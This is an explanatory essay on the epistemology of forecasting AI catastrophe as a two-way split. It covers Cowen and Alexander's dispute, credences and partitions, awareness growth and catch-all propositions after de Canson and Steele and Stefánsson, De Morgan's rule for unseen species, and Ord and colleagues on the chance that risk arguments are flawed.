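# "Catastrophe or not": two-way partitions of AI outcomes and what they guarantee

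## What a two-way split is and why it is used for AI

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence often give a single probability, usually called P(doom), that it will end in catastrophe. Definitions of P(doom) vary. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, an essay on such forecasts, uses the term for the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people in every area) takes over, drives humanity extinct, or both.

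Anyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe is using a two-way split. Either the catastrophe happens or it doesn't, and the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 100%. The split is attractive because it seems to leave nothing out. A list of scenarios can miss one, but every future, including those nobody has thought of, either contains a catastrophe or doesn't. Philosophers and forecasters disagree about how much this helps a forecaster.

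### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues against putting much weight on predictions of AI doom. He writes that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the longer-run effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and says that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". On this view, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster) is a distant possibility, but so is every other future one might imagine, and Cowen thinks the fact that it ranks alongside them should not impress anyone very much. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than how a changed society would hold together, so people who keep arguing about the far future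 tend to talk themselves into pessimism.

Cowen still favours work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and he had funded some of it. But he concludes that "we should take the plunge". He anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that the long calm most living Americans have known is ending anyway, so the question is whether they benefit from the disruption. He expects large benefits from AI, including help against other existential risks, and sees no case for waiting while China builds its own.

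The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that AI will be fine because we have no idea how it will go. Alexander is right that safety doesn't follow from uncertainty, but he is a little unfair to Cowen, whose answer about the plane is that there is no alternative. That argument doesn't require AI to be safe.

Alexander then tries three stronger versions of the argument. The first is that Cowen may mean inventions almost never kill everyone, so a low base rate should stand until somebody produces strong evidence against it. Alexander objects that the base rate depends on which cases one counts. A hundred major inventions with no extinctions give a rate of roughly 0 percent, while about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species of hominid wiped out its predecessor give roughly 100 percent.

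Another version gives extinction a 1 percent chance because it is one possibility among a hundred. This fails because the possibilities are neither equally specific nor equally likely. Alexander's example is an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might kill everyone, but they might also be scientists, or missionaries, or long dead, or short of uranium. By inventing more harmless stories like these, anyone could make the chance of death as low as they liked. The last version gives any unproven claim a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to the doctors who took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread of the new coronavirus as a reason to relax.

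Cowen reasons about specific scenarios and treats existential risk as one of them. He never divides outcomes into catastrophe and no catastrophe. But "AI causes a catastrophe" covers every scenario that ends in one. Suppose there are a hundred scenarios, each with a probability of 1 percent, and thirty of them end in catastrophe. Then the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, even though each scenario is unlikely. So one can accept everything Cowen says about scenarios without knowing whether the total probability of catastrophe is high or low.

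Alexander uses the split, although his charge of fallacy doesn't depend on it. He puts the risk at a rounded 33 percent and the chance that it won't happen at 66 percent. He describes the 33 percent once as existential risk and once as human extinction, which need not be the same event. He also says that someone who knows nothing at all about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a 50 percent probability. This rule depends entirely on dividing the possibilities into a statement and its negation, each with half the probability.

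The rule of answering 50 percent when totally uncertain works poorly when there are more than two possibilities. If someone considers separately whether the starship's crew are scientists, missionaries or long dead, and answers 50 percent each time, the probabilities add up to 150 percent, when mutually exclusive possibilities can total at most 100. Alexander could fairly reply that someone who knows the three answers exclude one another is not totally uncertain. But hardly anyone is totally uncertain about AI either, and Alexander himself doesn't use 50 percent for it.

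*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* describes a similar dispute between two characters. Alice thinks every plausible route leads to an AGI takeover and gives a high probability of doom. Bob tells her that people are bad at predicting technology and that she ought to lower her estimate. According to the essay, Alice and Bob are equally uncertain about the future but disagree about whether things go well or badly by default. A new program, for example, usually fails on its first run, and fixing one bug tends to expose another, so a programmer's ignorance of the details is no reason to expect success. A commenter objected that nobody can know failure is the default without relying on the model of AI that Bob doubts. The author conceded that the essay alone should not persuade a sceptic that the probability of doom is high. That seems right, because uncertainty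 by itself does not make either half of the split more likely.

People use the split partly because it makes their views easier to compare. Alexander complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, or 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that Alexander cites as the median AI researcher's answer in a survey. If Cowen gave a probability of catastrophe, readers would know which he meant. A coarse prediction can also be right even when the details are wrong. The same essay gives the example of people who said in February 2020 that covid would very probably be a disaster. They were right about that, though they usually got the details wrong.

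### Outcomes, credences and partitions

The outcome space, which statisticians usually call the "sample space", is the set of all possible outcomes that a probability assignment covers. Smithson's *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes* gives an example of an outcome space that people knew only in part. During the pandemic, officials planned lockdowns around the known variants of the virus, while another variant might already have been emerging.

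A proposition is a claim that is true or false in each outcome, so one can treat it as the set of outcomes in which it is true. Its complement is the set of outcomes in which it is false. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident in a proposition has a credence of 0.8 in it. A partition divides the outcome space into cells that do not overlap and together cover the whole space.

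Most philosophers who work with credences hold that they should behave like probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, this means that credences in the cells of a partition should never be negative and should sum to 1, and that the credence in any larger proposition should be the sum of the credences in the cells inside it. One argument for this rule is that someone who breaks it can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, and will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so buying both means spending $105 to win $100.

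Let C be the event that AI causes a catastrophe, and not-C its complement. The two cannot overlap, and together they cover every possible outcome. In the lecture notes *Probability Theory*, Knill (2026) describes this with the old logical phrase *tertium non datur* ("there is no third").

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.10 in C. If opinions must extend to every proposition that can be built from C with "and", "or" and "not", the forecaster must also have an opinion about not-C, about "C or not-C", which is true in every outcome, and about "C and not-C", which is true in none.

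| Proposition | How to reach it | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| C | starting point | 0.10 |
| not-C | "not" applied to C | 0.90 |
| C or not-C (certain) | "or" applied to both | 1 |
| C and not-C (impossible) | "and" applied to both | 0 |

The process stops there because negating or combining these propositions only gives propositions already in the table. For example, the negation of the certain proposition is the impossible one, and "C or the impossible" is just C. Aldridge, in *MA40042 Measure Theory and Integration*, gives these four as the smallest such collection that a single set generates, provided the set is neither empty nor the whole space. The certain proposition has credence 1 and the impossible one 0 whatever the forecaster thinks about AI, and the credence in not-C is 1 minus the credence in C, so the credence in C determines the other three.

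A partition with *n* cells generates 2<sup>*n*</sup> propositions, one for each way of choosing cells to join together, and fixing the credences in all of them takes *n* − 1 numbers.

The forecaster's 0.10 is the sum of 0.06 for a takeover by AI systems and 0.04 for misuse, in which people use AI to bring about the catastrophe. Any case in which AI systems end up in control counts as a takeover, even if a person set it off. With takeover, misuse and not-C as the cells, there are eight propositions, and two free numbers determine all their probabilities. Someone who hears only "10 percent" learns the total for catastrophe but not how it divides between takeover and misuse.

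This forecaster's 0.06 and 0.04 add up to the full 0.10, which leaves no probability for any other kind of catastrophe. The forecaster does not break down the 0.90.

### What happens when someone thinks of something new

A sub-scenario is a more specific way one cell of a partition could come true. Takeover, for example, is a sub-scenario of C. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. You think the film will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. "A French thriller" is a sub-scenario of "a French film".

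Awareness growth means starting to consider a possibility one had not thought of before. It need not be dramatic. Steele and Stefánsson's examples in *Beyond Uncertainty* include a person who compares careers by pay, hours and prestige and only later remembers health, and the early industrialists who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect.

There are two common ways to model growing awareness of what might happen. Refinement splits an existing cell into finer ones. Suppose you are at the cinema with four possibilities in mind, and in each the film is either a thriller or a comedy. If you realise that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, each possibility divides in two. Expansion adds possibilities that lay outside the old outcome space. If you realise that the film might be a drama, then "thriller or comedy" was never a partition, because it left out a possibility.

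A catch-all is the proposition "something other than the possibilities I have spelled out". In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) gives the example of someone holding a wrapped book who thinks it might be a novel or a collection of poems, and who has never heard of short stories. The catch-all here is "neither a novel nor poems", which would include short stories. Many philosophers distrust catch-alls because they see no principled way to decide how much credence to give them, but de Canson defends them.

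If you ask only whether a film is a thriller or not, a drama counts as "not a thriller" even if you hadn't thought of dramas. The basic appeal of "catastrophe or not" is that it likewise covers outcomes nobody has described. Those outcomes fall under "not catastrophe" (not-C) if they aren't catastrophic, along with outcomes that people have described at length, such as AI systems turning out to be easy to control. The forecaster's 0.90 probability for not-C covers both kinds.

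### Four possible guarantees

The simplest guarantee a partition might offer is coverage, meaning that every outcome falls in one of its cells. Hardly anyone denies that a two-way split has coverage in some sense, though Steele and Stefánsson hold that the certain proposition "A or not-A" covers only the possibilities the agent is aware of. People disagree about what follows from coverage. It might also provide a reasoned credence for each cell, a credence that stays stable when people think of new scenarios, or a number that can guide action. A forecaster could have any one of these without the others.

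The probability rules require only that reasoned credences in C and not-C sum to 1, so 0.10 and 0.90 are allowed in either order. Some philosophers permit any coherent starting point. Others want credences spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a long-standing source of controversy. The trouble is that the result depends on how the outcomes are divided. Spreading credence evenly over C and not-C gives catastrophe one half, while spreading it evenly over takeover, misuse and not-C gives catastrophe two thirds, even though both partitions cover every outcome.

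A separate question is whether the probabilities should stay the same when the forecaster learns of a new possibility. A route to catastrophe that is neither takeover nor misuse would clearly belong in C, but it is much less clear whether the 0.10 should then rise. Pettigrew remarks that philosophers who study credences have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account of how to respond to new possibilities.

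*Beyond Uncertainty* gives an example about action, loosely based on events in Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or keep uprooting it by hand. Her credence is 0.9 that the moth will eat the cactus and 0.1 that it won't. That split is exhaustive, but she has overlooked the possibility that the moth might eat native plants instead and become a pest itself. This possibility falls under "the moth does not eat the cactus", so her 0.1 already covers it and may even be the right number. But she has assumed that the worst this outcome could bring is some wasted resources and a cactus that keeps thriving. In the real case the moth did eradicate the cactus, though some other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly.

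She had also not thought of other options, such as a targeted chemical. Cowen's answer about the plane likewise depends on what other options there are. Two people can agree on a credence of 0.10 in catastrophe and still disagree about whether to go ahead with AI, because they disagree about what the alternatives are.

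## The case that a predicate and its negation leave nothing out

A forecaster with a credence of 0.10 in AI catastrophe (C) has a credence of 0.90 in not-C, which includes outcomes that nobody has thought of. De Canson, writing about books and physics rather than AI, gives the most thorough defence of having such a credence. The standard theory of credences has two rules: credences obey the laws of probability, and someone who learns a piece of evidence adopts the credences they already had on the supposition that the evidence was true (conditionalisation). De Canson argues that awareness growth is no reason to give up either rule, though many philosophers think it forces a change in the theory.

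### How C brings not-C with it

A forecaster who has a credence in C also has one in not-C, because the set of propositions that are assigned probabilities must be closed under negation. But what not-C covers depends on the outcome space. If the space contained only the scenarios the forecaster had thought of, not-C would cover only the non-catastrophic ones among them.

De Canson's next step rules this out. On the standard theory, the whole space represents what is necessary, meaning what has to be true however things turn out. Philosophers disagree about whether this necessity is logical, metaphysical (what could not have been otherwise) or, as she suggests, a matter of what one could work out by reason alone. The argument holds on all three views, because none of them makes necessity depend on which scenarios a person has heard of. A harmless future that nobody has imagined is still possible,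 so it is in the space, and since it contains no catastrophe, it is in not-C. Anyone with a credence in C therefore already has a credence in not-C, which covers all such futures.

De Canson thinks the catch-all follows from the two steps above even if no new idea ever arrives, so the usual reason for adding one, to leave room for later ideas, gets things backwards. Someone who wonders whether it will rain must also have a credence in its not raining, and nobody regards "no rain" as a mysterious leftover. One could just as well start with "dry" and get rain as "not dry". Similarly, a forecaster could start with "humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI without a catastrophe" and get catastrophe by negating it. The laws of probability concern only the logical relations between propositions, so they give no basis for calling either half the leftover.

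### Three types of awareness growth

The person with the wrapped book has thought of novels and poems but has never heard of short stories. De Canson describes three ways this person's awareness might grow. In orthogonal growth, they realise that the book might be a paperback or a hardback. This is unrelated to genre, so every genre divides in two. In internal growth, they realise that poems can be in prose or in verse, which divides only "poems". In lateral growth, they learn about short stories, which are incompatible with both novels and poems.

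As far as de Canson knows, everyone in the debate models orthogonal and internal growth as refinement. They disagree about lateral growth. Many philosophers model it as expansion, because short stories seem to come from outside "novel or poems", but de Canson models it as refinement too. On her account, the person always had a credence in "neither a novel nor poems", and on hearing of short stories they split it into "short stories" and "something else still". For illustration, a credence of 0.2 might split into 0.15 and 0.05, with the credences in novels and poems unchanged. Her claim is about which propositions the person has credences in, and she leaves open how those credences ought to change.

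On this view, all awareness growth is learning to tell possibilities apart. The philosopher David Lewis treated a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. In those terms, the person had grouped together all the worlds in which the book is neither a novel nor poems. That group already included the worlds in which it is short stories, and the person can now pick them out.

The three types have counterparts for a forecaster who has thought of takeover by AI systems and of misuse by people:

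| Type of growth | What the forecaster realises | What splits |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Either companies or governments might build the most powerful systems | Every cell |
| Internal | A takeover might involve one system or many | "Takeover" |
| Lateral | An automated laboratory might release a pathogen by accident | "A catastrophe that is neither takeover nor misuse" |

A new scenario without a catastrophe would split not-C in the same way. So if de Canson is right, every scenario a forecaster later thinks of was already in either C or not-C.

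A catastrophe by some other route, such as the accident in the last row, is possible, so on the standard theory it has its own cell. The forecaster who divided 0.10 into 0.06 for takeover and 0.04 for misuse has in effect given that cell a credence of 0. Conditionalisation can never raise it, because the new credence in a proposition is the old credence in the proposition and the evidence together, divided by the old credence in the evidence. If the proposition started at 0, the numerator is also 0. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, illustrates the problem with Einstein's general theory of relativity. Physicists who had divided all their credence among the older theories would have had to give Einstein's theory 0 when it appeared and keep it there whatever the evidence.

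The two-way split avoids this problem. Someone who gives C a credence of 0.10 without saying how it divides can assign part of it to laboratory accidents when they come up.

De Canson concedes that a person might be convinced that novels and poems are the only possible genres. For that person, "neither" would not be a possibility, so learning about short stories could not split it. A forecaster might likewise be sure that takeover and misuse are the only conceivable catastrophes. She replies that these people have mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one, and that the standard theory already had a problem with such mistakes because it requires everyone to recognise every necessary truth, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. The reply is fair, but it means that the guarantee holds for an idealised reasoner. Failing to think of a third possibility is also different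 from ruling one out, a distinction de Canson later pressed against Steele and Stefánsson in *On Algebra Relativisation*.

### Can anyone assess a catch-all?

The standard complaint about catch-alls is that nobody can have a reasoned credence in them. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon wrote of their "utter intractability". The decision theorist Richard Bradley asks what basis we could have for settling the probability of possibilities we know nothing about. In *New theory about old evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) treat a catch-all as having no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses".

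Their example of a food inspector shows the difficulty. She orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1 percent chance of being infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions, and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive, which has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and about one in 3,000 if it is careless, so the results favour carelessness by a factor of 3.2 million. She then realises that the test strips might be contaminated, in which case five positives would have been certain.

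The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and we need it to tell whether the evidence counts for or against the hypothesis. The inspector can work out the likelihood for a careful kitchen, a careless one and, once she has thought of it, a batch of bad strips. Before she thinks of the strips, she can't work it out for "something else", because she doesn't know what that is.

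If this is right, the forecaster can't justify the 0.90 credence in not-C, because nobody can say how probable the present state of AI would be if things were going to turn out well in a way nobody has imagined. The forecaster then can't justify the 0.10 credence in C either, since the two have to sum to 1.

Critics of catch-alls have suggested several ways to avoid giving them a single numerical probability. Abner Shimony, who brought the idea of a catch-all into this debate in 1970, advised against assigning it any number. Wenmackers and Romeijn represent it by a set of probability assignments and separate new hypotheses from it as they come up. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that this method loses ordinary Bayesians' guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and offers a version that restores a form of it. Romanovskiy prefers Wenmackers and Romeijn's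 proposal to the others that use a catch-all, but finds no good argument that everyone must always include one.

John Earman worries that if the catch-all does have a probability, each new theory will draw its own probability from it, leaving less for later theories. If the catch-all started at 0.2 and every new theory took half of what was left, the first would get 0.1 and the fourth just over 0.01, only because the fourth was proposed later.

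### De Canson's replies

Suppose the person with the wrapped book knows that the friend who gave it loves experimental literature. Then they have good reason to think it is probably neither a novel nor a poetry collection, even though they can't say what else it might be. De Canson gives another example from physics. Henri Poincaré wrote of theories that people abandon after a few years in favour, so that ruins pile up on ruins. A physicist impressed by this history could be confident that nobody has formulated the true theory yet. Neither person knows the content of the catch-all, but both know something about it that bears on how likely it is.

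She also doubts that anyone can say what it takes to know a proposition's content in the relevant sense. Requiring someone to list every instance is too strict, since nobody can list every novel. Requiring them only to recognise an instance is too weak, because the person with the book would recognise one that was neither a novel nor poems. Asking for an example doesn't help either, since "the nearest book that is neither" picks one out. And if someone with no training in physics hears that supersymmetry and quantum gravity are the two candidates for a fundamental theory, they understand "something else" about as well as either candidate.

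Many ordinary propositions are just as hard to assess. A person who has never talked to the friend about novels or poems may have no idea which is more likely. Scientists often understand two theories well but can't choose between them because the evidence doesn't clearly favour either. If difficulty were a reason to leave a proposition out, Bayesians would have to leave out much of what they study.

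These replies show that someone can have a reasoned credence in a catch-all, but they don't supply one for AI. The person with the book can be confident because they know the friend's tastes, and it is not obvious what comparable knowledge a forecaster has about AI. The physicist's reasoning carries over better. People have mostly failed to foresee what large technological changes would bring, so the future of AI will probably be something that nobody has described. But that is a credence in all unimagined outcomes together, both disasters and pleasant surprises, and it doesn't settle how much belongs in C.

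A forecaster can avoid part of this difficulty by assessing C and subtracting from 1, without examining what not-C contains. One commenter in an online discussion took roughly this position. They put doom below 10 percent but could not say what the other possibilities looked like. They agreed with Cowen that the future is hard to predict, thought it was getting harder, and said that even someone who put doom at 1 percent should be highly concerned and want action.

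The commenter's position is coherent. One can be confident that a wrapped book isn't a dictionary without having any idea what it is. However, the commenter's uncertainty explains only why one shouldn't be confident of doom. It doesn't explain a credence in doom below 0.10, because that means being more than 90% confident that doom won't happen. To justify that confidence, one needs some reason to think that doom in particular is unlikely, just as one can doubt that the book is a dictionary because few people give dictionaries as presents.

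### Counting past surprises

A more direct approach is to estimate the chance of a surprise from how often surprises have happened. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Zabell, 1992) discusses the mathematics of this, which statisticians call the sampling of species problem. In the problem, a naturalist arrives in unfamiliar country and notes down each animal. A crow is no surprise, but the naturalist might never have considered a giant panda, which is different from having considered it and given it a probability of 0. The task is to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a species the naturalist doesn't know about.

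In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed an answer. If the naturalist knew of *t* species beforehand and has now seen *N* animals, then

P(the next animal is of an unknown species) = 1 / (*N* + *t* + 1)

and the chance that it belongs to a particular one of the *t* species, seen *n* times so far, is (*n* + 1) / (*N* + *t* + 1).

One can get these probabilities by drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball of a different colour for each of the *t* known species, plus one black ball. Whoever draws a coloured ball puts it back with another of the same colour, and whoever draws the black ball puts it back with a ball of a new colour. Each draw adds one ball, so after *N* draws the urn holds *N* + *t* + 1 balls, one of them black.

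Suppose the naturalist knows of crows, sparrows and pigeons, and has seen four crows and two sparrows. Then *N* is 6 and *t* is 3, so the urn holds ten balls. The next animal has a 5 in 10 chance of being a crow, 3 in 10 of being a sparrow, 1 in 10 of being a pigeon and 1 in 10 of being something else. The naturalist can calculate that last probability without knowing anything about pandas.

But there is only ever one black ball, so the chance of a new species depends on how many animals the naturalist has seen, not on how many of them were new species. Suppose two naturalists who know no species in advance see ten animals each. One sees five crows and five sparrows, and the other sees four crows and one animal from each of six other species. The rule gives both of them a 1 in 11 chance that the next animal will be a new species, which can't be right.

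There are two ways to fix this. The first generalizes the urn by giving the black ball a weight θ (theta), so that the chance of a new species becomes θ / (*N* + *t* + θ). If θ is 9, the expected number of species in the first ten animals is about seven, which is what the second naturalist saw, and the chance that the eleventh will be new is 9 in 19, or 47 percent. The second fix is an estimator due to the statistician I. J. Good, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes* (Cohen and Sackrowitz, 1990) examines this estimator. It gives 6 in 10 for the second naturalist and 0 for the first, though it would be unwise for the first to conclude that the next animal cannot be a new species.

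Zabell shows that De Morgan's rule is less arbitrary than it looks. The naturalist can have opinions in advance about the pattern of sightings, such as whether the third animal will be of the same species as the first, even without having heard of the species. If patterns with the same group sizes are equally probable whatever the order of the sightings, a natural way of representing ignorance gives De Morgan's formula. Statisticians have used related methods to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew, including those he never wrote down.

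Applying this to AI is harder. Someone would have to decide what counts as a sighting and what counts as a new species, the same difficulty Alexander raised about base rates for inventions. The order of events would also have to be irrelevant, so that a surprise from the age of steam was as informative as one from last year. If prediction is getting harder, as the commenter believed, that assumption fails. Even a good estimate of the chance of an unforeseen kind of event would not give the chance that the event is harmful.

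Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, reason from past surprises without giving a numerical estimate. They model people as players in a game who may be unaware of some of the ways it could go. In their example, the owner of a firm hasn't thought of a possible innovation that would raise its value, and the buyer hasn't thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower it. Each is willing to trade at a price that would have been different if they had known what the other knew. Grant and Quiggin prove that a player in such a model can never believe that there is something she is unaware of, because her beliefs cover only the possibilities she has considered.

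They then argue that she has good grounds for accepting it anyway. On their definition, past experience supports a claim if she believes it was true at some point and doesn't believe it was ever false. A player who has discovered new possibilities knows that "there is something I am unaware of" used to be true of her, and she can never have found it to be false. She can also find support in other people, since if everyone else she observes is unaware of something, she probably is too.

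This is sensible, but a single past surprise satisfies the definition, so it can't distinguish a forecaster who is often surprised from one who rarely is. Grant and Quiggin also admit that inductive arguments can support opposite conclusions, as when a president is too unpopular to win re-election but the economy has improved. Their result supports giving some credence to unimagined possibilities, but it doesn't establish how much.

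### How often risk arguments are wrong

Instead of counting surprises in the world, one can count mistakes in arguments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report which concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. What the report really provides is the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. Then

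P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not-A) P(not-A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The formula relies on a two-way split. The argument is either sound or not, and "not" covers every way in which it could fail, including ways that nobody has noticed. Lord Kelvin, for example, calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He couldn't have allowed for radioactive heating, since nobody had discovered radioactivity, but he could have allowed for being wrong.

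In their worked example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is therefore one in a million, which makes the overall estimate about a thousand times higher than the report's one in a billion. They apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that their method is wrong and readers should take such reports at face value, the estimate still rises to about one in ten million.

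A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic, judging by the figures Ord and colleagues collect:

| What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals would retract if all of them were as closely scrutinised as the top ones | 0.1 to 1 percent |
| Errors in the dose of a drug given in hospital | 1 to 2 percent |
| Flawed statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11 percent |
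| Spreadsheets in real-world use in which auditors found errors | about 88 percent |

These figures measure different things, and a rounding error in a table needn't ruin an argument. But retractions give only a lower limit on the number of flawed papers, because journals fail to retract many of them. Long arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake than short ones. An influential safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven had about 30 steps, and a one in ten thousand chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of a mistake somewhere. The analysis had put the danger at less than two in a billion per year. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a real gap in the safety argument, which they repaired.

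There is a track record of sorts for P(not-A), but none for P(X|not-A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues call P(X|not-A) the hardest part of the formula to estimate and say few would dispute that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. They use the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine near Geneva, as an example. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, and the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, then running it is acceptable only if P(X|not-A) is below 0.15 percent. They saw no argument for a figure that low.

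With AI the missing term matters even more, because nobody would put the chance of a flawed argument as low as one in ten thousand. Suppose the forecaster's 0.10 is the probability of catastrophe if a certain argument about AI is sound, and the forecaster is 70 percent confident that it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes 0.07 to the total probability. The case where it is not contributes 0.3 times P(X|not-A), so the total could be anything from 0.07 to 0.37. Someone whose argument makes catastrophe nearly certain should usually lower their estimate to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

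*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI to the *Challenger* space shuttle, answers the complaint that there are no objective probabilities for AI. It replies that there were no large statistical trials for the shuttle either, and that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, so the difference is one of degree. That is a good answer for P(A), since researchers can check how often experts' arguments fail in other fields and adjust for how speculative this one is. It is much less help with P(X|not-A). Estimating that from experience would require records of what happened in a number of cases where people built AGI and the leading argument about the danger turned out to be flawed.

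## The case that "not" covers only what the reasoner can conceive

De Canson's argument relies on an outcome space that contains every possible future, including those nobody has thought of. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson doubt that such a space belongs in an account of how a person reasons. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, they build the space from what the person is aware of. "Not catastrophe" then means everything in that space except catastrophe, which leaves out any future the person has never conceived of.

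### Building a space from what a person is aware of

A basic proposition is a simple claim without "and", "or" or "not". A possibility assigns "true" or "false" to every basic proposition the person is aware of. The person discards any possibilities that seem inconsistent, and the rest make up the space.

The cinema example has four basic propositions: the film is French, it is German, it is a thriller, and it is a comedy. Each can be true or false, which gives sixteen assignments. You think the film has exactly one of the two languages and exactly one of the two genres, so you discard twelve assignments and keep four. "French thriller" is the assignment in which "French" and "thriller" are true and the other two are false.

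Within this space, "not a thriller" consists of "French comedy" and "German comedy". If you give each of the four possibilities a credence of 0.25, your credence in "not a thriller" is 0.5, all of it assigned to comedies.

Steele and Stefánsson call the number of basic propositions true in a possibility its length. Refinement makes some possibilities longer, while expansion adds possibilities without making any longer. Adding easy and hard dialogue is refinement, because it turns your four possibilities into eight and increases their length from two to three ("French", "thriller", "easy"). Adding dramas is expansion, because it turns the four into six, all still of length two.

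Once you have thought of dramas, "not a thriller" includes them, so the same words cover a larger set of possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson accept this, and treat a proposition as picking out different sets of possibilities at different stages of a person's awareness. "Thriller or not a thriller" had a probability of 1 all along, even though it didn't cover dramas at first.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the only possibilities are takeover, misuse and AI that is easy to control. Then not-C means "AI is easy to control", and the 0.90 is a credence in that. If the forecaster later realises that AI progress might stall for good, not-C will also include that future, which the original 0.90 didn't cover.

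### The objection to catch-alls

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a person can make sense of the obvious remedy, which is to add "something else" to the list. A complement is defined only relative to a larger whole. To understand "everything other than the possibilities I can describe", a person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, but by assumption they can't describe some of its members. The complete set might not even be a coherent notion. Steele and Stefánsson therefore question whether the catch-all means anything definite to the person, which is a more basic objection than the complaint that nobody can tell how probable it is.

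Steele and Stefánsson concede that the worry might apply too widely. Some propositions are more abstract than others, with no sharp line between them, and people have credences in all sorts of things whose content they couldn't spell out. So they allow that a person may entertain a catch-all proposition, and deny only that rationality obviously requires everyone to have one. If there is such a requirement, they would rather argue for it separately than build it into the model.

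They also consider letting the modeller add a catch-all on the person's behalf, with probability zero. This makes the catch-all well defined, but it describes the person from the standpoint of someone wiser, whereas they want to describe the person's own reasoning.

In their book *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two kinds of catch-all. They object to the objective kind, which stands for all the other ways the world might be. They use a "subjective catch-all" for people who expect their awareness to grow. It stands for possibilities that a person can't specify but thinks they might have left out. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, use a similar device called "shadow propositions". These stand in for claims that a person suspects exist but can't articulate, and a real claim can replace the shadow proposition when the person becomes aware of it. Someone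 who isn't sure whether they have missed anything considers some states with shadow propositions and some without.

A forecaster has a subjective catch-all if they think "there are probably outcomes I haven't thought of", but not if they have never considered whether they might have missed some. Steele and Stefánsson's general model doesn't require forecasters to have one.

### When C is the only basic proposition

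Suppose a forecaster thinks only about whether catastrophe occurs. This single basic proposition, C, has two assignments, "C is true" and "C is false". If the forecaster considers both possible, they discard neither and get the two-way split, without needing a catch-all or a survey of all possible futures.

Now the forecaster thinks of takeover, which counts as a catastrophe. There are four assignments:

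| C | Takeover | Does the forecaster keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | Yes, as a catastrophe with a takeover |
| true | false | Yes, as a catastrophe without one |
| false | false | Yes, as no catastrophe |
| false | true | No, because a takeover is a catastrophe |

The possibility "C is true" has split in two. One of the new possibilities has length two, while the original had length one, so by Steele and Stefánsson's test this is a refinement of C.

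The test gives a less clear result for a harmless scenario. Suppose the forecaster thinks of a permanent stall in AI progress and takes it to rule out catastrophe. "C is false" had length zero, since no basic proposition was true in it. It now splits into a possibility of length one, in which progress stalls, and one of length zero, in which it doesn't. One of these is longer than the original, so the change counts as a refinement of not-C. But Steele and Stefánsson usually describe a possibility by listing only what is true in it. Described that way, the old space contained "C" and a blank, while the new one contains "C", "stall" and a blank, which looks just like expansion.

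A more reliable check is to take a new possibility, delete the new propositions from it, and see whether what remains is a possibility the person already had. Deleting "drama" from "French drama" leaves a French film that is neither a thriller nor a comedy, which was one of the twelve assignments you discarded. The space therefore expands when someone has to bring back an assignment they had discarded. The forecaster who started with C alone discarded nothing. Deleting whatever they add later leaves either "C is true" or "C is false", and they had both from the start. So on Steele and Stefánsson's own model, nothing can expand the space beyond C and not-C.

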